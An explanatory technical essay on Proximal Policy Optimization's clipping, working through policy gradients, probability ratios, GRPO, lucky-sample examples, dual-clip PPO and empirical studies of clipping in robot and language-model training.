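# PPO's clipping: trust regions, catastrophic forgetting, and learning speed under noisy rewards

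## The PPO algorithm and the argument for clipping

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more probable. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It was later applied to language models, and Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard for them in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*.

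Schulman and colleagues added clipping, PPO's best-known component, to keep one batch of data from moving the model far from the version that generated the data. Many people who teach or use PPO also believe that clipping creates a "trust region", that the trust region prevents a model from forgetting what it already knew, and that this protection is worth slower learning when rewards are noisy.

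### Policies, rewards and advantages

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In PPO the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. For example, a simulated walking robot in a certain posture can take a short step or a long one, and its policy gives the short step a probability of 0.6 and the long step 0.4. The reward is the distance covered, 1 for a short step and 3 for a long one, so the policy earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 on average. An action's advantage is how much better it does than that average, so the long step has an advantage of +1.2 and the short step −0.8.

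The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters so that expected reward rises fastest. For each sampled action a in situation s, the algorithm finds the direction that makes the action more probable, written ∇ log π(a|s), and multiplies it by the action's advantage A. The average over all samples is the estimate:

g = average of A · ∇ log π(a|s)

Suppose the robot's choice depends on one parameter, the log-odds of the long step. Then ∇ log π is 0.6 for the long step and −0.4 for the short one. The gradient is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.6 × (−0.4) × (−0.8) = 0.48. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 adds 0.24 to the parameter, which raises the probability of the long step from 0.40 to about 0.46.

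In real training, the advantages are unknown and have to be estimated. The robot sees only one outcome of each step, which may have gone well by luck, and the step also affects everything that comes after it. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value function, to predict the total reward still to come from each situation. The advantage estimate is roughly the difference between the reward that followed and the value function's prediction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the high variance of policy gradients to these estimates, which often rest on a few samples, each strongly affected by chance.

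### The training loop

PPO works in iterations. At the start of each one, the algorithm freezes a copy of the current policy, called the old policy, and runs it for a fixed number of time steps while recording situations, actions and rewards. It then estimates an advantage for every recorded action. Next, it splits the batch into minibatches and takes a gradient step on each, going through the whole batch several times. These steps change the current policy but not the old policy or the recorded data. The next iteration replaces the old policy with the current one and collects a new batch.

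For their robot benchmark, Schulman and colleagues used batches of 2,048 time steps, minibatches of 64 and ten passes over each batch. With a single robot collecting the data, this gave 320 gradient steps per iteration and about 490 iterations in a run of one million time steps. For Atari, they ran eight copies of a game for 128 steps each and made three passes over the data in minibatches of 256, which gave only 12 gradient steps per iteration.

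The formula for g holds only for actions drawn from the current policy, which changes with every gradient step, so it would be cleaner to take one step per batch and then discard the batch. But collecting data is slow. A robot has to walk, or a simulator has to run, for every data point. A language model has to write out every answer token by token, which often takes longer than the learning. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that generation took 49% of the time of a training step on their base workload and 58% on one with longer reasoning; the earlier measurements they collect range from about 70% to over 90%. *SortedRL* (2026) gives 15 to 20 minutes as typical for one round of generation with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Engineers therefore want more than one gradient step from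 each batch. The method in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) takes this furthest, generating a large fixed set of answers and making many updates on it before generating more.

Reusing a batch makes its data stale. Suppose that after some gradient steps the robot's policy gives each step length a probability of 0.5. The average reward from the posture is now 2.0, so the true advantage of the long step has shrunk to 1.0, but the batch still contains the old value of 1.2. Long steps make up 40% of the batch, while the current policy would take them half the time. A robot that takes more long steps also ends up in different postures, which may be missing from the batch. Schulman and colleagues warn that taking many plain policy gradient steps on the same data often produces "destructively large policy updates".

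Some systems add another source of staleness by generating new answers during training to keep their hardware busy. Gholipour and colleagues describe how a batch may then come from a policy several versions behind the current one.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

PPO compares the current policy with the old one using the probability ratio r, which is the probability of a sampled action under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. When the robot's policy has moved from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5), the ratio is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for the long step and 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 for the short one. At the first gradient step of an iteration, the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1.

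Weighting actions by the ratio, a method called importance sampling, partly corrects for the stale data. If each long step in the batch counts 1.25 times, the share of long steps rises from 40% to 0.4 × 1.25 = 50%, which is what the current policy would have produced. This corrects the mix of actions, but not the outdated advantages or the postures missing from the batch.

Clipping also applies to the ratio. With a clip range of ε = 0.2, the interval is 0.8 to 1.2, and PPO's objective does not increase further when a good action's ratio rises above 1.2 or a bad action's ratio falls below 0.8. The robot's long step has a ratio of 1.25, which is already above 1.2, while the short step's ratio is still inside the interval.

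Each ratio describes one action, but two other quantities compare whole distributions. One is total variation (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. Here it is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, the probability mass that has moved from one action to the other. Qi and colleagues point out that TV is also half the average of |r − 1| over actions drawn from the old policy, which again gives ½ × (0.6 × 0.167 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.1.

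KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two policies' probabilities. From the old policy to the current one, it is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020. Schulman and colleagues measured about the same value between the policies before and after the first PPO iteration on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions and, unlike total variation (TV), has no upper limit. If the current policy never took the long step, TV would be 0.4, but the KL divergence from the old policy would be infinite, because the old policy still sometimes takes that step. By Pinsker's inequality, TV² is at most half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small TV, but KL can be large even when TV is small.

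### PPO on language models

A language model is a policy. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A 500-token answer is a sequence of 500 actions, each with its own ratio. The reward is usually a single number for the finished answer.

That number can come from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score outputs in place of human judges. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the classic method. Human labelers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and PPO then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The labelers agreed with one another only about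 73% of the time, so the reward model learned from inconsistent rankings. Reward noise means error in the reward. Averaging over many samples removes random error but not systematic error, such as a reward model's bias toward long answers.

For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace the reward model. It compares the final answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests.

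*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO for language models. GRPO drops the value function, which is typically about as large as the policy, and instead samples a group of answers to each question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the answer gets that same advantage. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question's rewards. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping unchanged, so Qi and colleagues count it as a form of PPO.

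Language-model training reuses its batches far less than the robot experiments did. *EPIC* (2026) describes splitting 512 answers into eight minibatches and making one pass over them, which gives eight gradient steps per iteration. The main GRPO run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) split 8,192 answers into 16 minibatches, also for one pass. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, so every ratio equals 1 when the gradient is computed and clipping has no effect.

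### The old policy and the reference policy

Training a language model with PPO often involves two frozen models that are easy to confuse. The old policy is the model that generated the current batch, and PPO replaces this model at every iteration. The reference policy is the model from which reinforcement learning started, and in the standard set-up it stays fixed for the whole run.

Clipping compares the current policy only with the old policy. A separate KL penalty discourages the current policy from diverging from the reference policy. To limit over-optimisation of the reward model, InstructGPT's training subtracted a multiple of the log ratio between the current policy and the starting model from the reward at each token. GRPO puts the penalty directly into its objective, which therefore contains both the clipped ratio to the old policy and an unclipped KL divergence from the reference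 policy.

Over many iterations, the policy can move far from the reference policy even if every ratio stays within the clipping interval around the old policy. For example, if a token starts with a probability of 1% and its ratio reaches 1.2, the edge of the usual interval, in each of 25 iterations, its probability ends at about 95%.

In practice, the reference model can change during training. The run in *DeepSeek-R1* replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps, and the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* does the same at the start of each outer round. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many recent projects that train models to reason have dropped the KL penalty, so their objective has no reference policy.

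### The argument in five premises

The usual case for clipping, as it appears across courses, handbooks and research papers, breaks down into five premises.

1. Lucky samples can push an unclipped policy far away. An action that did well by chance gets a large positive advantage, and repeated gradient steps on the same batch keep raising its probability. Bad luck can do similar damage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a spiral in which one unlucky batch leads the policy to produce garbage, the garbage earns low rewards, and the next gradient makes matters worse. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the reason it feeds on itself: a bad policy collects bad data.

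2. Clipping removes the gradient that does this. Once an action's ratio has moved past the edge of the interval in the direction its advantage favours, the sample stops pushing. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a guide for practitioners, describes this as removing the incentive for the new policy to get far from the old one.

3. The result is a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the old one that estimates made from the old policy's data can still be relied on. The term comes to PPO from its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the two policies explicitly. An open course by walkinglabs pictures a boundary: the policy moves safely inside it and may not step outside. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that PPO's clipping defines this region.

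4. The trust region prevents catastrophic forgetting. Belcic and Stryker, in *What is catastrophic forgetting?*, define this as a network's loss of previously learned tasks after training on new data. It differs from policy collapse, a fall in performance on the very task being trained, but popular accounts often merge the two. The online book *Foundation Model Engineering* describes a single aggressive update after which a model "forgets its pre-trained syntax" and writes gibberish, calls this policy collapse, and presents PPO as the solution. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) credits clipping with averting catastrophic shifts in language generation by keeping the policy near the "original" one, which two sentences later has become the "previous" one. The more careful *CLaaS* (2026) cites research that links constrained probability changes to less forgetting, and separately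 describes clipping as a constraint on updates from stale data.

5. When rewards are noisy, the stability is worth the lost speed. Hugging Face's *The intuition behind PPO* teaches that smaller updates are more likely to converge on an optimal solution, whereas too big a step can send the policy "off the cliff", with a slow recovery or none. The price is real, since a clipped sample contributes no gradient. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the choice of clip range as a trade-off: a low value cuts off the gradients of many tokens and hurts performance, and a high one risks instability. That run used an ε of 10, fifty times the value that Schulman and colleagues had suggested.

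## How lucky samples push an unclipped policy too far

Chance can give an ordinary action a high estimated advantage, and repeated gradient steps on the same batch turn that error into a large change in the policy. Training can also go wrong without any lucky samples, and clipping cannot prevent every failure.

### Errors in the estimated advantage

Suppose a robot has two actions, and each earns a reward of 0 or 8 with equal chance. Both average 4, so the true advantage of each is 0. But the advantage estimated from a single sample is +4 if the action happens to earn 8, and −4 if it earns 0.

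The value function adds its own errors, which are often large. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, found that the value function for a simulated walking robot was off by about 50%, even though it fitted its training targets well. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested the value function of a 7-billion-parameter language model that PPO was training on competition mathematics. They estimated the true success rate of each partial solution by having the model finish it 256 times and counting the correct answers. The value function came within 0.05 of that rate at most 65% of the time, and it often rated hopeless partial solutions as good. Given five possible next steps, it picked the best one hardly more often than chance for most of the training. When the value function overrates a position, the step that led there gets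 too much credit.

GRPO avoids the value function's errors, but it gives a useless sentence in a correct answer the same advantage as the decisive step. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of solving the problem.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) shows that small groups of answers add another error. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and the average reward in these groups tends to be too low on very easy questions and too high on very hard ones. If a model solves a question 95% of the time, a right answer has a true advantage of 0.05 (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation). In a group of eight with one wrong answer, the average reward is 0.875, so each right answer gets 0.125, which is 2.5 times its true advantage. If the model solves the question only 5% of the time,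 a right answer has a true advantage of 0.95 but gets at most 0.875. So GRPO gives too much credit to successes on easy questions and too little to rare successes on hard ones, where one might expect luck to do the most harm.

A reward model's systematic errors also enter the advantages, and more samples do not remove them.

Ilyas and colleagues also measured how far chance errors distort the gradient. They compared gradients from about 2,000 samples, a usual batch size for robots, with a nearly exact gradient from ten million. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, the correlation between the two was poor and sometimes zero or negative. Larger batches brought the estimates closer to the true gradient. The robots still improved with the noisy estimates, so many noisy steps can add up to progress.

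### One lucky sample, used ten times

Take the two actions again, each with a probability of 0.5. The batch contains one sample, in which the first action earned 8, so its estimated advantage is +4 and its true advantage is 0. The policy has one parameter, the log-odds of the first action, whose probability is p. The unclipped objective is r × advantage. The gradient of r with respect to the log-odds is r × (1 − p), so with a step size of 0.1 each gradient step adds

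0.1 × 4 × r × (1 − p)

to the log-odds. The first step adds 0.1 × 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, which raises p from 0.50 to 0.55. The second step uses the same sample with the same advantage of +4, although the robot has tried nothing new. After three steps p is about 0.64, and after ten it is about 0.84, with a ratio of 1.68. Ten steps per sample is also what Schulman and colleagues used for their robots.

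The objective doesn't limit this increase. Since r = p/0.5, the objective equals 8p, which is highest when p = 1. The steps shrink as p approaches 1, but that would happen with any sample, even one that provides only weak evidence.

An action that starts out rare moves much faster. The table compares the effect of the same sample and step size on an action that starts at 50% and one that starts at 1%.

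| Gradient steps | Starting at 0.50: probability (ratio) | Starting at 0.01: probability (ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 (1.10) | 0.015 (1.5) |
| 3 | 0.64 (1.29) | 0.07 (6.9) |
| 4 | 0.68 (1.37) | 0.50 (50) |
| 5 | 0.72 (1.44) | over 0.999 (100) |
| 10 | 0.84 (1.68) | over 0.999 (100) |

The ratio causes this acceleration. It multiplies every step, so each increase in the rare action's probability makes the next step larger. The ratio can reach 100 for an action that starts at 1%, but only 2 for one that starts at 50%.

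In a real batch, each gradient step averages over many samples, so good and bad luck partly cancel. The next batch can also correct the error, but a policy that takes the first action 84% of the time takes the second only 16% of the time, about a third as often as before. That batch therefore contains less evidence about the action that the update wrongly made less likely.

### Extreme gradients

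In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) measured how gradients change as the policy moves away from the old one. They recorded the gradients of individual samples on eight simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs of each. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve, so a few samples can dominate an average.

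At the first gradient step of an iteration, every ratio is 1, so the extreme gradients came entirely from the advantages, mainly negative ones. Positive advantages, which include those of the lucky samples in premise 1, had no comparable outliers. At later steps the advantages stayed fixed, but the gradients became much more extreme because the ratios did.

The mathematics of continuous actions explains why ratios become extreme. A robot's policy usually draws each action, such as the force on a joint, from a bell curve. If training widens the curve, actions far from its centre become many times more probable than before. Garg and colleagues cite a formula for the tail index, a number that falls as extreme values become more common:

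tail index = σ² / (σ² − σ_old²)

Here σ² is the variance of the current policy's curve, and σ_old² is the variance of the old policy's curve. When σ² is twice σ_old², the index is 2 and the ratio has infinite variance. Language models show a similar pattern. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) reports heavy-tailed ratios when the training data is very stale.

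To see whether this hurts learning, Garg and colleagues trained a version of PPO that doesn't clip the ratio, the value function's objective or the gradient. With ten passes per batch and a learning rate of 0.00008, compared with 0.0003 for ordinary PPO, the KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. With 20 passes the scores fell, and with 30 the training became unstable, even though the KL divergence was still limited. So reusing each batch more often hurt learning before the policy had moved far on average, probably because a few samples had extreme ratios.

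A further experiment supports this explanation. The same team split each minibatch into eight blocks, averaged the gradients within each block and took a kind of median of the eight results, so that a few outliers could not dominate. Without any clipping, this method came close to ordinary PPO's performance on seven of the eight tasks. Much of the benefit of clipping on simulated robots may therefore come from removing outliers.

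### Language models trained without clipping

In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of clipping on a language model. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient method, and the group-relative version subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, as GRPO does. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems, sampling eight answers per question.

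They made the data stale on purpose. In one setting, they updated the copy of the model that generated answers only every 16 gradient steps and held each batch back for another eight steps, so the answers were 8 to 23 steps out of date. In the harshest setting, called "offline", all the answers came from the starting model.

Unclipped REINFORCE collapsed, but GRPO with the usual clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2 did not. GRPO performed almost identically when it kept the clipping but no longer multiplied the gradient by r to correct for stale data, so clipping is what prevented collapse. A much wider interval, from 0.4 to 3.0, made learning faster and remained stable in every setting except "offline". All the runs capped the overall size of the gradient and used a learning rate of one millionth, so these safeguards alone were not enough to prevent collapse.

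This supports the claim that an unclipped policy can go badly wrong, but it does not show that lucky samples are the cause. In the settings with delayed data, each batch was used for only one gradient step, so no lucky sample counted ten times. Extreme ratios cannot be the cause either, because REINFORCE does not use the ratio. Unlucky samples are one possible cause, because without the ratio, the push against an action does not weaken as the action becomes rare. In the two-action example, ten steps with an advantage of −4 lower p from 0.5 to about 0.16 if the ratio multiplies each step, and to about 0.05 if it does not.

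*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* found direct evidence of this kind of damage. In its experiment, the model trained for 1,024 updates on each large set of answers, with ratios allowed between 0 and 5. It learned quickly and then collapsed. Just before the collapse, tokens from below-average answers had become far less probable than they were under the old policy. Once such an answer contained a token whose ratio had fallen below 0.0001, removing the rest of the answer from training was enough to prevent the collapse, so the harm came from repeatedly making bad answers less probable rather than from reinforcing lucky good ones.

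Training on stale data can favour the wrong action even when every reward is exact. In an example from Yao and colleagues, three actions earn 0, 0.8 and 1, and the policy that generated the data takes them with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Its average reward is 0.58. The push towards each action is its share of the data times its advantage over that average, which gives 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 for the second action and 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 for the best one. If unclipped REINFORCE keeps training on this data, the policy settles on the second-best action because the data contains more of it.

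### What clipping cannot stop

Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of an iteration, however large the step, because every ratio is still 1. With a step size of 1 instead of 0.1, the lucky sample raises p from 0.50 to 0.88 in a single step.

Clipping never takes effect in a training run with only one gradient step per batch. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model this way on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. GRPO improved at first and then collapsed, and the policy ended far from the reference policy. The paper's alternative method, which skips answers to which the current model already assigns very high probability, remained stable.

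With two gradient steps per batch, GRPO was stable with clipping and unstable without it. But Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, stayed stable without clipping for the test's 300 steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its smaller updates.

Training on fresh data does not always collapse. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran far larger experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model and found that a basic policy gradient was the most stable method when they used each batch for one step. When they split a batch over several steps, they needed both clipping and a technique that fixes which parts of the network process each token. Unlike GRPO, their basic method did not divide by the standard deviation, and it corrected for small numerical differences between the software that generates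 answers and the software that trains on them. Either difference might explain why it did not collapse.

### Other ways to limit the damage

Several other measures reduce the harm from a lucky sample:

- **A smaller step size.** With 0.01 instead of 0.1, ten steps on the lucky sample raise p only to 0.55.
- **Larger batches.** If 64 independent samples of the action share the gradient, the typical error in their average advantage falls from 4 to 0.5, and ten steps move p by about 0.06. This works less well for a robot that rarely meets the same situation twice.
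- **Normalised advantages.** Dividing by the standard deviation in a group of eight limits any advantage to about 2.65. But it also enlarges trivial differences when all the rewards in a group are nearly equal, and Garg and colleagues found outliers even though they normalised their advantages.
- **Less reuse.** One step on the lucky sample raises p to 0.55, compared with 0.84 after ten.

Unlike these measures, clipping acts on each sample separately, depending on how far that action's probability has already moved. A smaller step size shrinks the update from every sample, including those with accurate advantages. Yao and colleagues raised the learning rate of the runs with the narrow clip range up to tenfold, but these runs still did not match the run with the wide range. Changing the learning rate therefore cannot reproduce all the effects of changing the clip range.

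Clipping does not make stale data safe, however. In GRPO experiments with clipping, *BAPO* (2025) found that older data led to more clipped tokens and less stable training. Clipping also doesn't correct the advantage, so the lucky sample keeps its +4. But the sample's ratio passes 1.2 on the third gradient step, when p is 0.64, and clipping can prevent the remaining seven steps, which would otherwise raise p to 0.84.

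## How clipping switches the gradient off

PPO blocks those seven steps by changing the objective. Without clipping, each sample contributes r·A, the probability ratio times the advantage. Schulman and colleagues replaced this with

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

The clip function leaves r unchanged inside the interval and replaces it with the nearer endpoint outside. With ε = 0.2, it turns a ratio of 1.5 into 1.2 and 0.5 into 0.8. The min then takes the smaller of the two products, and PPO maximises the average over the minibatch.

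### When the gradient vanishes

If the min picks r·A, the sample contributes the same gradient as it would without clipping, r·A·∇ log π(a|s). If it picks the clipped product, the sample's value is 1.2·A or 0.8·A. These values don't depend on the current policy, so their gradient is zero. The outcome depends on the sign of the advantage and the position of the ratio:

| | r below 0.8 | r from 0.8 to 1.2 | r above 1.2 |
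|---|---|---|---|
| Good action (A > 0) | r·A, full gradient | r·A, full gradient | 1.2·A, no gradient |
| Bad action (A < 0) | 0.8·A, no gradient | r·A, full gradient | r·A, full gradient |

As the table shows, the gradient vanishes for a good action only when the ratio is above 1.2, and for a bad action only when it is below 0.8. The common summary that PPO's gradients vanish whenever the ratio leaves the interval from 0.8 to 1.2 is therefore only half right. *BAPO* writes PPO's gradient with these one-sided conditions, so a token with a positive advantage contributes while r < 1 + ε, and a token with a negative advantage contributes while r > 1 − ε.

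In the two remaining cases outside the interval, a good action has become less probable or a bad one more probable. This happens because all samples share one network's parameters, so a gradient step that helps in one situation can hurt in another. Suppose the walking robot's long step has an advantage of +1.2, but updates for other postures have lowered its probability from 0.40 to 0.20. The ratio is 0.5, so r·A is 0.6 and the clipped product is 0.96. The min is the unclipped 0.6, so the gradient remains and the next step can raise the probability again.

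These repairs are uneven because the full gradient still contains the factor r. The gradient is multiplied by 0.1 for a good action whose ratio has fallen to 0.1, so the action recovers slowly, and by 5 for a bad action whose ratio has risen to 5.

Clipping affects training only through the condition that switches the gradient off, not through the value that replaces the ratio. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* that the gradient is the same if the objective replaces the ratio with 1, its starting value, instead of with the edge of the interval.

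### What the min is for

If PPO maximised clip(r)·A alone, the gradient would be zero whenever the ratio was outside the clipping interval, whatever the sign of the advantage. With the robot's long step at a ratio of 0.5, small changes in the ratio would leave the clipped product at 0.96, so this sample could not help restore the lost probability.

The min prevents this. Schulman and colleagues call the result a pessimistic bound, since the clipped objective is never higher than the unclipped one. The clipped objective excludes a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective, and includes it when the change makes the objective worse.

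*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested PPO without the min. Both PPO and a variant that decides when to clip using the KL divergence from the old policy instead of the ratio failed on all the simulated robot tasks in the comparison. Far fewer samples were outside the limit with a worse objective value than at the start of the iteration when the min was included, which fits the explanation that samples get stuck without it.

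### The lucky sample with clipping

In the two-action example, the lucky sample has an estimated advantage of +4, and two gradient steps on it raise the ratio to 1.196. This is just inside the clipping interval, so the third step still uses the full gradient. It raises the ratio to about 1.287 and p to about 0.643.

From then on, the objective for this sample stays at 1.2 × 4 = 4.8, so its gradient is zero. The remaining seven steps change nothing and p stays near 0.64. Clipping has therefore prevented more than half of the error that ten unclipped steps would cause.

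Clipping works the same way in the opposite direction for an unlucky sample with an advantage of −4. The ratio falls to 0.90, 0.804 and then 0.713, where the gradient becomes zero, so p stays near 0.36 instead of dropping to 0.16.

Clipping makes the most difference for rare actions. If an action starts at 1% probability, the first gradient step raises its probability ratio to about 1.5, which is already outside the clipping range. With clipping, the action stays at about 1.5%, while the unclipped objective raises it above 99.9% in five steps.

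In all these examples the clip acts only after the ratio has crossed the edge, so the size of the last step determines the overshoot. Clipping also doesn't pull the policy back, because the objective is flat beyond the edge and a ratio of 1.287 gives the same objective value as one of 1.2. The objective therefore puts no hard limit on the ratio. In a real network, gradients from other samples can push the ratio further out, and so can the optimiser. Schulman and colleagues used Adam, which includes a running average of past gradients in each step, so the lucky sample's first three gradients still have some effect after its own gradient has stopped.

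### The 2017 comparison and the choice of 0.2

The original evidence for clipping comes from Schulman and colleagues, who compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Swimmer, Reacher and two pendulum-balancing tasks. They trained each version for one million time steps per task with three random seeds, which gave 21 runs per version. They scored each run by its average total reward over the last 100 episodes. They then rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1, and averaged them over the 21 runs.

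The alternatives to clipping subtracted a penalty from the objective, proportional to the KL divergence between the old policy and the current one. In the fixed version, the penalty's weight stayed the same throughout training. In the adaptive version, the algorithm doubled the weight after an iteration whose KL divergence was more than 1.5 times a target, and halved it when the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5.

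| Objective | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | weight 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fixed KL penalty | weight 1 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | weight 3 | 0.72 |
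| Fixed KL penalty | weight 10 | 0.69 |

The unclipped version averaged −0.39, below a random policy, because it ended far worse than it started on one task, HalfCheetah, which involves a two-legged running robot. The average is therefore a poor guide to how it did on the other six tasks.

The comparison also put the unclipped objective at a disadvantage. Every version made ten passes over each batch with a learning rate of 0.0003, and the team tuned only the clip range and the settings of the KL penalties. Fewer passes or a lower learning rate would have made the unclipped updates smaller, as in the experiments by Garg and colleagues. The result is good evidence that clipping lets PPO reuse a batch many times at this learning rate, but weaker evidence that PPO can't learn without clipping.

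With a clip range of 0.2, clipping scored higher than all seven KL penalty settings, but at 0.3 it scored lower than four of them. With three seeds per task, a difference of a few hundredths in score could be due to chance.

The usual clip range of 0.2 was the best of three values tested on seven small tasks, and there is no theoretical reason to prefer it over other values. For Atari, Schulman and colleagues started the clip range at 0.1 and shrank it steadily to zero over training. Some later methods for language models raise only the upper limit.

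Later robot experiments support keeping the clipping range fairly narrow. Wang and colleagues tried ε = 0.6 and, separately, removed clipping entirely, with ten seeds per task. Both versions failed on all the tasks, and their performance fluctuated wildly during training. Wang and colleagues presented this as a partial answer to Ilyas and colleagues, who had found that PPO also fails if it keeps clipping but drops details such as reward scaling. Ilyas and colleagues had concluded that PPO's performance depends heavily on these implementation details rather than on clipping. The two results are compatible, since PPO may need both clipping and the implementation details.

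A good clip range is not enough on harder tasks. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports tests on Humanoid and on Ant, a four-legged robot. Neither was among the seven tasks used to test PPO in 2017. With a fixed learning rate, PPO soon stopped improving on both, whatever the clip range. Lowering the learning rate during training helped, but good settings for Humanoid were still hard to find.

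### The gap for bad actions and the dual clip

One case in the table has an unbounded gradient. When a bad action (A < 0) has become much more probable, the min keeps the unclipped term r·A, and r can be very large.

Suppose an action's probability was 5% under the old policy and is 50% under the current one, so its ratio is 10. A sample with an advantage of −4 then contributes −40 to the objective. With the step size of 0.1 from the earlier example, one gradient step lowers the probability from 50% to about 12%. If the ratio were 1, the same step would lower it only to 45%. The larger correction is useful if the action is bad, but if the sample was merely unlucky, the action loses most of its probability because of noise.

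Good actions have no such gap. Their objective cannot exceed 1.2·A, and their gradient shrinks as the ratio falls.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem at Tencent. They were training a policy to play one-on-one matches of *Honor of Kings*, a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game, with 600,000 processor cores and 1,064 graphics processors. Data on this scale came from many versions of the policy, some of them quite different from the current one, so large ratios were a serious risk. Their solution, dual-clip PPO, adds a second limit for negative advantages:

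max( min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ), c·A )

The constant c is greater than 1. With c = 3, the sample above contributes −12 instead of −40, and because −12 is a constant, its gradient is zero. A bad action's gradient is now nonzero only while its ratio is between 0.8 and 3.

The min keeps the gradient for bad actions that have become more probable so that PPO can undo the change, but the dual clip removes this correction in the most extreme cases. A bad action at ten times its old probability, for example, stays there unless other samples or the next batch bring it down.

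The policy that Ye and colleagues trained beat top professional players, but their system had several other new components, so this result does not show how much the dual clip contributed. Tencent's researchers used the dual clip again in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) to avoid unstable training. According to Wu and colleagues, it is now the default in a training framework for language models.

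### How often clipping acts

Clipping has no effect when each batch gets only one gradient step, because every ratio is still 1. But if a single pass over the data is split into 16 minibatches, the policy has already changed by the second one, and clipping can take effect from then on.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled four answers to each question and took one gradient step on them, with ε = 0.2, before moving on to the next question. At least one token had a ratio outside the interval in 1,057 of 434,000 steps (0.24%), and in none of an earlier set of 27,500 steps.

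In theory, the first count should also have been zero. But the software computed the old probabilities with the network in evaluation mode and the new ones in training mode, which can give different results for the same token. The count also includes tokens outside the interval that kept their full gradient, because it doesn't depend on the sign of the advantage. Clipping therefore affected at most 0.24% of the steps.

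When PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, clipping acts more often, but it can still be rare. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train two language models of about 7 billion parameters, Pythia and Llama, on two sets of human preferences, one about summaries and one about helpful and harmless dialogue. In every combination of model and dataset they tried, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average.

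They then switched clipping off for both the policy and the value function, and the reward rose slightly. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates vary less than those of a robot that starts from random behaviour. The policy changes slowly from one iteration to the next, so few ratios get far from 1.

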